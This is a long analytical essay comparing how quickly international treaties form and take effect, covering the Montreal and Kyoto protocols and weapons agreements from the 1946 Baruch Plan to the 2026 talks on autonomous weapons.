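Governments choose which treaties to write, so any comparison of the treaties' speed is hard to interpret. Downs and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a school board member who attends concerts in a district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, without considering that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

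Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one of their examples, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5% cut. As cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that doubt they can punish one another for long will therefore tend to choose the 5% treaty, which they can probably ratify quickly because it changes so little.

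The same reasoning applies to wide membership. A hypothetical treaty requiring a 2% cut in a pollutant might attract 180 states within a year, while one requiring a 30% cut might attract 40 in six years. The first would attract more states sooner because it requires less. A table of dates would make treaties with more members look faster, but adding members to the second treaty wouldn't speed it up.

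Even when members and non-members differ greatly, the treaty may not have caused the difference. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studies an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade, and asks whether states comply because of their legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to make it. If only countries that had already decided to cut their pollution joined a treaty, pollution would fall among members and not elsewhere, even though the treaty had changed nothing. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that this selection is a real problem but disputes von Stein's statistical method and argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise.

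Comparing each country before and after it joins doesn't fully solve the problem, because conditions may be improving everywhere. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that some recent evidence in favour of human rights treaties may reflect such long-term trends. A country that ratified a treaty while its record was steadily improving would look better afterwards even if the treaty had no effect.

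Problems that have not led to a treaty are the hardest cases to study. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues identify tactical nuclear weapons, small arms, deforestation and information privacy as problems on which governments had concluded no regulatory agreement. Leaving out such cases can make governance look much faster than it is. Suppose ten hazards are discovered and six lead to treaties, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 years. The median for those six is two years. If the other four never lead to a treaty and are counted as taking longer than nine years, the median for all ten is six years.

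One partial remedy is to start from proposals instead of finished treaties. The dataset behind *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (Kreps) covers arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. It can include failed negotiations that a list of treaties in force would miss, but not agreements that diplomats thought too hopeless to propose.

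## The ozone and climate agreements compared

Ozone depletion and climate change are unusually similar problems. In both, gases released in one country harm people everywhere, and rich countries caused most of the early damage. Yet governments have cut emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals by more than 95%, while greenhouse gas emissions are still rising more than thirty years after the first climate treaty. General national attitudes to the environment don't explain the difference, because the United States pushed hardest for ozone controls while Europe urged caution, and the two then swapped roles over climate (Sunstein, 2008, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

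### From a hypothesis to universal membership

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer, which shields life from harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. They are so stable that they reach the stratosphere before breaking apart and releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, and a few other countries, including Canada, Norway and Sweden, did much the same. Richard Benedick, who later led the US negotiators, recalls in *Avoiding Gridlock on Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007) that this informal accord temporarily lowered world CFC use by 30%.

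Treaty talks began in 1981 but soon stalled. The United States wanted to restrict uses of CFCs, starting with aerosols, while the European Community preferred to limit production capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed governments to research and cooperation but set no controls. Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to Benedick (2018), the tiny yearly increases in chlorine had given no warning of such a sudden loss. In September 1987, after nine months of negotiation among about 30 countries, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

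| Stage | Year | Years since the 1974 warning |
|---|---|---|
| A few countries ban most CFC aerosols (first norm) | 1978 | 4 |
| Vienna Convention, without controls | 1985 | 11 |
| Montreal Protocol signed, requiring a 50% cut in CFCs | 1987 | 13 |
| Protocol enters into force | 1989 | 15 |
| Members agree on a fund for poorer countries | 1990 | 16 |
| Deadline for rich countries to stop making and using most CFCs | 1995 | 21 |
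| Every country has ratified | 2009 | 35 |
| Deadline for developing countries to do the same | 2010 | 36 |

Whether people describe this history as fast or slow often depends on when they start counting. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice and Could Do It Again*, marvels that the negotiations took nine months. *Negotiating agreements on global change*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, calls the Protocol the product of a seventeen-year process. Countries signed the treaty just over two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and it entered into force less than four years after the discovery.

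Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came long before every country had joined the agreement. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at the start. By 1993, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, had fallen by about 60%. The last country ratified the agreement sixteen years later.

### What drew countries in

The treaty's minimum-participation clause is one of four features that might explain why it spread. *Article 16* of the Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), an OECD report, lists 20 large users in that year, including the United States with 32% of consumption and the European Community with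 30%. If either had stayed out, nearly all the others would have had to join. Small users therefore couldn't bring the treaty into force by themselves, but no single country could block it, as each of 44 states can block the nuclear test ban. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the clause allowed, so the clause caused no delay. Whether it made any country join sooner is unknown.

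The second feature is the ban on trade with non-members. Members stopped importing the main CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. From 1993, exports to non-members counted towards the exporting country's own consumption limit, which gave it a reason to persuade its customers to join.

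South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules worked. Its own production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed members to consider restricting goods made with CFCs, even if the goods contained none. South Korea joined in 1992, and the threat of restrictions seems to have influenced its decision. A year later, members dropped the idea because detecting traces of CFCs in such goods would have cost more than it was worth.

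A trade ban has less effect on countries that can supply themselves. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) explains that China and India could have made their own CFCs and formed a rival trading bloc with other non-members. One forecast was that the two countries would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The treaty already gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals an extra ten years to comply, but few joined. By the time of the talks on the 1990 London agreement, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among developing countries to have joined.

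The third feature, money, changed their minds. China and India said openly that they would join only if rich countries helped to pay for the switch. In London, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to cover China and India. Developing and rich countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and a vote needs a majority of each group. China joined soon afterwards, India and Brazil followed in 1992, and almost all other developing countries joined later. China and India had stated their condition in advance, which is stronger evidence that money changed their minds than the timing alone would be.

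Offering countries both extra time and money led them to join sooner but made them slower to limit their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India. Both countries could legally increase their consumption, and using more before their limits took effect would give them higher limits. In 1996, China asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's committee eventually refused such requests and also ruled out paying to convert or close plants built after August 1995.

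The fourth feature lets members tighten the rules without a new treaty. A two-thirds vote of the members can change the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in late 1992 bound all parties from 22 September 1993. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen amendment.

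The ozone treaty allows a majority of members to impose deeper cuts on the rest, but members have made these adjustments by consensus, perhaps because everyone knows that a vote is possible. There is no sign that this feature attracted members, and it could have deterred them, but it greatly affected the outcome. Dutch and American researchers estimated that skin cancer rates would have doubled by 2100 under the original 1987 limits, but would peak at about 10% above normal around 2060 under the Copenhagen limits. The original treaty, which governments negotiated in nine months, would therefore not have solved the problem without later adjustments.

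The OECD report concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade ban and the fund. It suggests that the fund first brought in China and India, and that the shrinking market outside the treaty then left other countries little reason to stay out. This fits the earlier model of trade penalties, except that here members paid two large countries to help the treaty reach its tipping point.

### Were substitutes already available?

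DeSombre rejects the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because industry had replacements ready. DuPont, the largest American producer, had developed other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s but stopped looking for further CFC substitutes around 1980. It resumed only in 1986, when treaty talks were under way, and announced that October that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. DuPont therefore had reason to think substitutes were possible but did not yet have them.

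Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies had little reason to develop them unless customers would have to buy them. The treaty gave them reason to expect such a market, and governments also taxed CFCs. The US tax on the main CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, and by the mid-1990s many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. The high price also encouraged smuggling. One industry estimate put the black market's share at up to a fifth of the CFCs in use.

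*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) tested whether the Protocol prompted the research on CFC substitutes. An earlier version compared the substitutes with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. After governments signed the Protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. This is good evidence that an agreement can lower the cost of complying with it. It also helps explain why members could keep tightening the limits, since each round of research made the next cut cheaper.

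American producers also had a competitive reason to want a treaty. They expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and they didn't want foreign rivals to escape the cost. During the negotiations, DuPont and the industry's main lobby group both called for international controls. This fits the claim that wide adoption removes the fear of being undercut, but the companies began to support a treaty only when the alternative was regulation in the United States alone. The United Kingdom, where there was no such pressure, opposed deep cuts partly to protect its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

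### Many members, little restraint

The climate negotiators began in much the same way, with a framework convention in 1992, followed by a protocol to add binding limits. The table compares the two processes.

| Milestone | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | 1985 | 1992 |
| Protocol with binding cuts agreed | 1987 (2 years later) | 1997 (5 years later) |
| Protocol in force | 1989 (4 years) | 2005 (13 years) |
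| Result | CFC and halon output down about 60% by 1993 (8 years) | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions up about 75% between 1990 and 2024 (32 years) |

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 soon had more members than the ozone treaty had in its early years. By 2008, 180 countries had ratified it, but developing countries accepted no limits. The industrial countries promised to cut their combined emissions to 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, though some, including Australia and Norway, could increase theirs. For several industrial countries, economic change had already produced most of the promised cuts. The United States would have borne the largest real cost, but it signed in 1998 and never ratified.

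In 1997, before the final talks in Kyoto, the US Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that did not bind developing countries in the same period. As Sunstein notes, the Montreal Protocol would have failed this test, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Yet the Senate had ratified it unanimously. The objection to unequal treatment therefore can't fully explain the senators' opposition to such a climate treaty.

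The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on voluntary measures and has also attracted nearly every country, though the United States withdrew for a second time in January 2026. The climate agreements have probably done some good. Zaelke notes that early scenarios projected 4 to 7°C of warming by 2100, while current projections are 2.7 to 3.2°C. But the ozone treaty achieved much more for its own problem. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty*, observes that the Montreal Protocol did more than the Kyoto Protocol even to limit greenhouse gases.

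### Which differences matter most

The range of activities that produce greenhouse gases is a bigger obstacle to a climate agreement than the number of countries involved. Benedick calculates that 25 countries produce about 85% of these gases, fewer than the number that negotiated in Montreal. Governments could list the main uses of CFCs on a page, but burning fuel is part of almost everything an economy does.

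The cost of substitutes and the gain from acting alone are easier to compare, because US officials and economists estimated both while the government was deciding what to do. Sunstein gives the US figures in billions of dollars, using 1985 dollars for ozone and 1990 dollars for climate.

| Action | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
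| The same cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

If the costs of the two agreements were swapped, the United States would still have gained from the ozone cuts and lost from Kyoto. At a cost of $325 billion, it would have gained more than $1,000 billion by making the ozone cuts alone. At a cost of only $21 billion, it would have lost $9 billion from Kyoto. On these figures, cheap substitutes made the ozone treaty easier, but the decisive difference was how much the United States gained from its own cuts.

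The figures also suggest that the United States would have lost from Kyoto even if every country had complied, so the treaty was not a prisoner's dilemma for it. To benefit, the United States would have needed a cheaper treaty or one that did more to limit warming.

The benefit figures are much less certain than they look. The ozone estimate counts skin cancer deaths prevented up to 2165 and gives unusually high weight to distant benefits. The climate estimate is low partly because Kyoto required so little. One forecast was that it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. A treaty that also bound China and India would have brought larger benefits, so the contrast reflects the design of the treaties as well as the nature of the problems. Trade in emission permits could also have lowered the US cost, to $91 billion if it covered the whole world.

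The distribution of harm made a climate agreement harder to reach than an ozone agreement. One set of estimates put the damage from 2.5°C of warming at 4.9% of national income in India and 3.9% in Africa, but only 0.5% in the United States and 0.2% in China, while Russia would gain slightly. The estimates are old and speculative, but if governments believed something like them, the two largest emitters had less reason to act than India or African countries. With ozone, the countries that used most of the chemicals were also the most worried about them.

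### Can other treaties copy it?

This overlap between the worried and the responsible is central to DeSombre's case that the ozone treaty was too particular to copy. The chemicals were also few, man-made and mostly confined to industry, and some of the companies that made them could profit by selling the replacements. An oil company has no such easy way to benefit from the end of oil. She adds that the fund set an awkward precedent, since developing countries may now wait for payment before acting on problems that would cost far more to fix. She still thinks other negotiators could reproduce some of the treaty's features with effort.

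Others reply that the negotiating method matters more than the chemistry. In *An International Climate Success Story*, Rooper (2024) argues that governments should start with a small group of key partners and expand it, as the ozone treaty did. Benedick doubts that 190 countries could have negotiated the Montreal Protocol. He proposes separate agreements for different parts of the climate problem, such as a timetable for low-carbon vehicles agreed by the 15 or 20 largest carmakers and their governments. He would also begin with specific measures instead of overall targets. The early aerosol bans cut world CFC use by 30%, but he thinks governments would have rejected a 30% target as impossible.

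The main evidence for a general method comes from the same treaty. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed extending it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as substitutes. HFCs don't harm ozone but warm the climate. Members agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016, it took effect in 2019, and 172 countries had ratified it by January 2026. Zaelke, who campaigned for the amendment, credits an approach that Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme during the original negotiations, called "start and strengthen". The case shows that the approach can work for a problem other than ozone. But it provides little evidence about coal or oil, because HFCs came from the same industry, which again had replacements to sell, and the fund and the trade rules were already in place.

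Trade rules would be especially hard to transfer from the ozone treaty to a climate treaty. Customs officers could check a refrigerator for CFCs, but the ozone treaty's members gave up on restricting goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. Most of a climate treaty's trade rules would have to cover goods of this second kind, because the carbon dioxide emitted in making steel does not remain in the steel. Rooper accepts that a complete ban on trade with non-members would be impractical and suggests higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods. Importers would then have to rely on records of how each product was made, which are easier to falsify than the results of a chemical test.

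Methane could be a better test of the method. Since 2021, 159 countries and the European Union have joined a voluntary pledge to cut it. Zaelke wants binding rules for the oil and gas industry, beginning with a methane standard that the European Union, Japan and South Korea would apply to the gas they buy. Together they account for more than half of the world's natural gas imports, so even the countries least willing to sign a treaty would have to meet the standard to keep these customers, and they could not block it.

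## Weapons agreements with and without the great powers

Few countries can pressure a great power to give up a weapon it wants to keep the way large customers can pressure a gas producer. People who want to ban a weapon therefore often have to choose between a treaty the great powers will accept and a stricter one without them, and governments have tried both.

### Atomic energy in 1946

The first attempt at international control of atomic weapons began in January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than ten. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and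 inspect all other atomic activities. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a different plan. Under it, governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and would work out controls separately. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, because it expected America's friends to outvote it. It also objected to foreigners owning and inspecting mines and factories on its territory.

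The hardest disagreement was about which country would act first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Either country would be badly exposed if the other broke the agreement partway through. A minimum-participation clause can make countries start together, but it would not have protected them during the transition.

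The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan for international control of atomic energy in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

By Collingridge's reasoning, 1946 should have been a good time to act, since the arsenal was tiny and no civilian industry depended on the technology. But the Soviet government had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and many American leaders thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. Each government could therefore expect to bargain from a stronger position later. The early date also meant that nobody had experience of nuclear inspection or satellites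 to help with it.

Some of the Americans who wrote an earlier draft blamed Baruch for adding the clause on punishment and the veto. But even a softer text would have required Stalin to stop building a bomb, and there is little sign that he would have agreed.

### An unequal treaty that most countries joined

In 1958 Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1964 five countries had tested them, and the two largest nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, both wanted to keep a sixth from doing so. They submitted identical draft treaties in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

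The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

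Many governments accepted these terms because they gained from their neighbours' restraint. A country that would build a bomb only if its rival did faced something like an assurance game, and inspections gave it a reason to believe the rival's promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, so the treaty did not require a new inspectorate. The great powers could also apply pressure. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while under pressure from the United States, its protector, to abandon a weapons programme.

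The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not need all five nuclear powers at the start. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, but nuclear weapons are also expensive, and many countries that could have built them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

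Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up stronger inspection rules, which it published in 1997, but each country could choose whether to accept them.

The unequal terms made the treaty acceptable to the countries with nuclear weapons, but they have left the others with a lasting grievance. The conference that reviews the treaty ended without consensus in May 2026, its third failure in a row. In October, as Jiji Press reported in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries backed a resolution calling on the nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament obligations in full. China and Russia were among the seven that voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

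### A quick treaty and an inspected one

Inspection, which divided governments in 1946, also explains much of the difference between the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Diplomats in Geneva had usually discussed the two kinds of weapon together. In August 1968, the United Kingdom proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies depended on them less. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons whatever other countries did. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the two governments submitted identical drafts that August.

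The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian research centres. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after a defector had described it to the British.

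Negotiators on chemical weapons insisted on inspection and took much longer. A working group began in 1980, but the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. The United States wanted to keep a small stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and it held this position until 1991. Its insistence on wide adoption helped to delay the agreement. Meanwhile, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, although a 1925 treaty already banned their use in war.

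| Stage | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Separate work on a treaty begins | 1968 | 1980 |
| Governments agree on a text | 1971 (3 years) | 1992 (12 years) |
| Treaty enters into force | 1975 (7 years) | 1997 (17 years) |
| Inspectors confirm the destruction of all declared stocks | Never | 2023 (43 years) |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their weapons and the plants that made them, and inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make ingredients for weapons. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

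The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries, so no single government could hold it up. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which meant the treaty would take effect 180 days later, with or without the United States. If it joined late, the United States would have no say in the first decisions about how to run the inspectorate. Its chemical companies also wanted to avoid the treaty's limits on trade with non-members. The Senate approved ratification five days before the treaty took effect. The United States seems to have hurried because the treaty could start without it and staying out would have put it at a disadvantage.

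Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. The United Kingdom blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Investigators from the treaty's organisation could examine the Syrian attacks and name the air force units responsible, whereas nobody had the authority to do anything similar after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

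Negotiators agreed on the text of the biological treaty in a quarter of the time they needed for the chemical treaty. The biological treaty doesn't explain the American cuts, because Nixon had ordered them before it existed. Only the chemical treaty has reached the last row of the table, the destruction of all declared stocks, so it was faster by that measure even though it took 43 years. Governments could still have stocks they didn't declare.

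A slower biological treaty might not have been a better one, though, and the realistic alternative in 1971 may have been no treaty at all. Weapons makers can grow a large amount of bacteria from a small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, so inspectors have little to count. Members tried to negotiate inspections between 1995 and 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

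Still, the quick treaty had a drawback that may not show up in a comparison with having no treaty. Without inspections, even a country that kept its promise could not reassure its rival, and some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The ozone treaty also started with weak rules, but its members could tighten them by a two-thirds vote. Members of the biological convention make such decisions by consensus, and after more than fifty years they still have no inspectorate.

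### Landmines and cluster munitions

The United States and the Soviet Union had written or shaped all these treaties. In the 1990s, a group of mostly smaller countries tried to ban landmines without waiting for the great powers. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Human Rights Watch and other organisations founded in 1992, pressed for a total ban. In May 1996, governments negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, agreed on tighter restrictions but no ban.

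Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. Austria had a first draft ready, and the governments worked on it in meetings over the following year.

The group agreed on its goal before it started bargaining over the text. To take a full part in the final conference, in Oslo, a government had to endorse a declaration in favour of a total ban. Others could only observe. If the participants couldn't agree, they could decide by a two-thirds vote. Campaigners sat in the room, commented on drafts and told journalists which governments were trying to weaken the text. Mine survivors also took part, which made it harder for delegates to treat the weapon as a technical matter.

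The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea. The other countries refused, and it did not sign. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to grant the exceptions or give up the treaty. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either.

Norway copied the method ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people long afterward, as mines do. Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had drawn attention to the problem, but talks under the same consensus-based convention again produced no ban.

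| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus talks fail to produce a ban | May 1996 | November 2006 |
| Willing governments begin work towards a deadline | October 1996 | February 2007 |
| Governments adopt a text | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| Signing ceremony | December 1997, 122 states | December 2008, 94 states |
| Treaty enters into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |

The willing governments agreed on a landmine treaty in 11 months and a cluster munitions treaty in 15. These figures leave out the years campaigners spent building support, and the failed talks had already clarified what each government wanted. The process also selected for countries that were already willing, so their speed doesn't prove that a deadline would hurry reluctant ones.

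The cluster munition talks provide some evidence that negotiating without a veto can move reluctant governments. The United Kingdom wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave them up during the final conference in Dublin. In return, it got provisions that let members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions and that exempt some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets that each seek out a single target. Governments still compromised without a veto, but one that asked for too much risked the others finishing the treaty without it.

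Both treaties led to real disarmament among their members. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, and 157 of the 162 members report having none in stock. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million weapons.

The landmine ban also seems to have influenced some countries outside it. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States never ratified the treaty but gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks. This is compatible with Petrova's argument that a norm can spread despite opposition from great powers, but the United States later reversed course. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the campaign's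 annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, on the Trump administration's decision to lift earlier American limits. The report adds that American aircraft may have dropped anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't ban, in Iran in March 2026.

### Members that leave

When great powers stay out of a weapons treaty, its members can still face armed neighbours that it does not bind. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025, five of its neighbours gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, and the governments cited the "security situation in our region" (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*,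 2026). Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025.

These governments want the weapons as well as the legal right to have them. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. Together, that is more than a quarter of the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began.

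Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a country is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which Human Rights Watch says the treaty does not allow. It has since made and used mines, including some dropped by drones. The rule on wartime withdrawal was meant to stop members from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but it may also encourage a country that fears invasion to leave while still at peace.

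So far the departures look more like a response to Russia than the start of a general collapse. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which face no such danger, have joined too. But the threshold model also works in reverse, with each departure making the next a little easier. Poland has also talked of exporting mines to its allies.

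Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10% more than in 2024. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as non-members whose forces used mines during the period covered by the latest report. Armed groups can't join a treaty between states, and some in countries such as Colombia and Mali made and used their own mines.

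Casualties are an imperfect measure of what the ban has achieved. In Syria they rose by more than half as people returned to already contaminated land, so part of the toll comes from old weapons. Without the treaty, some of the 55 million mines its members destroyed might now be in the ground. But the members' restraint could not protect people in wars where non-members were laying mines.

### Autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

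Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have not yet produced a treaty, with or without the great powers. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that failed to ban landmines, decided to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three rounds of informal talks from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts followed. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

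Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban. In 1995, the convention's members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. But armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances. The United States had also decided against blinding lasers shortly beforehand. Countries that are developing autonomous weapons expect them to be much more useful than blinding lasers.

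By 2018, a clear majority of participants wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons the following year, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Majority call for a new ban treaty*, 2018). In 2021, negotiations were blocked mainly by Russia, the United States, India and Israel (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021), and the conference settled for ten more days of discussion in 2022. In 2023, members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

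No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and votes in its disarmament committee have been very one-sided. The United Nations recorded 164 votes to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The count was 161 to 3 in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and 156 to 5 in 2025, according to its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour. Support has barely changed, but the request has become stronger, from a report on governments' views in 2023 to negotiations in 2026.

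Support also grew within the convention. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By early September there were 70, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, or whether their behaviour was predictable and traceable.

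### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted the one in November 2026 to lead to a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead.

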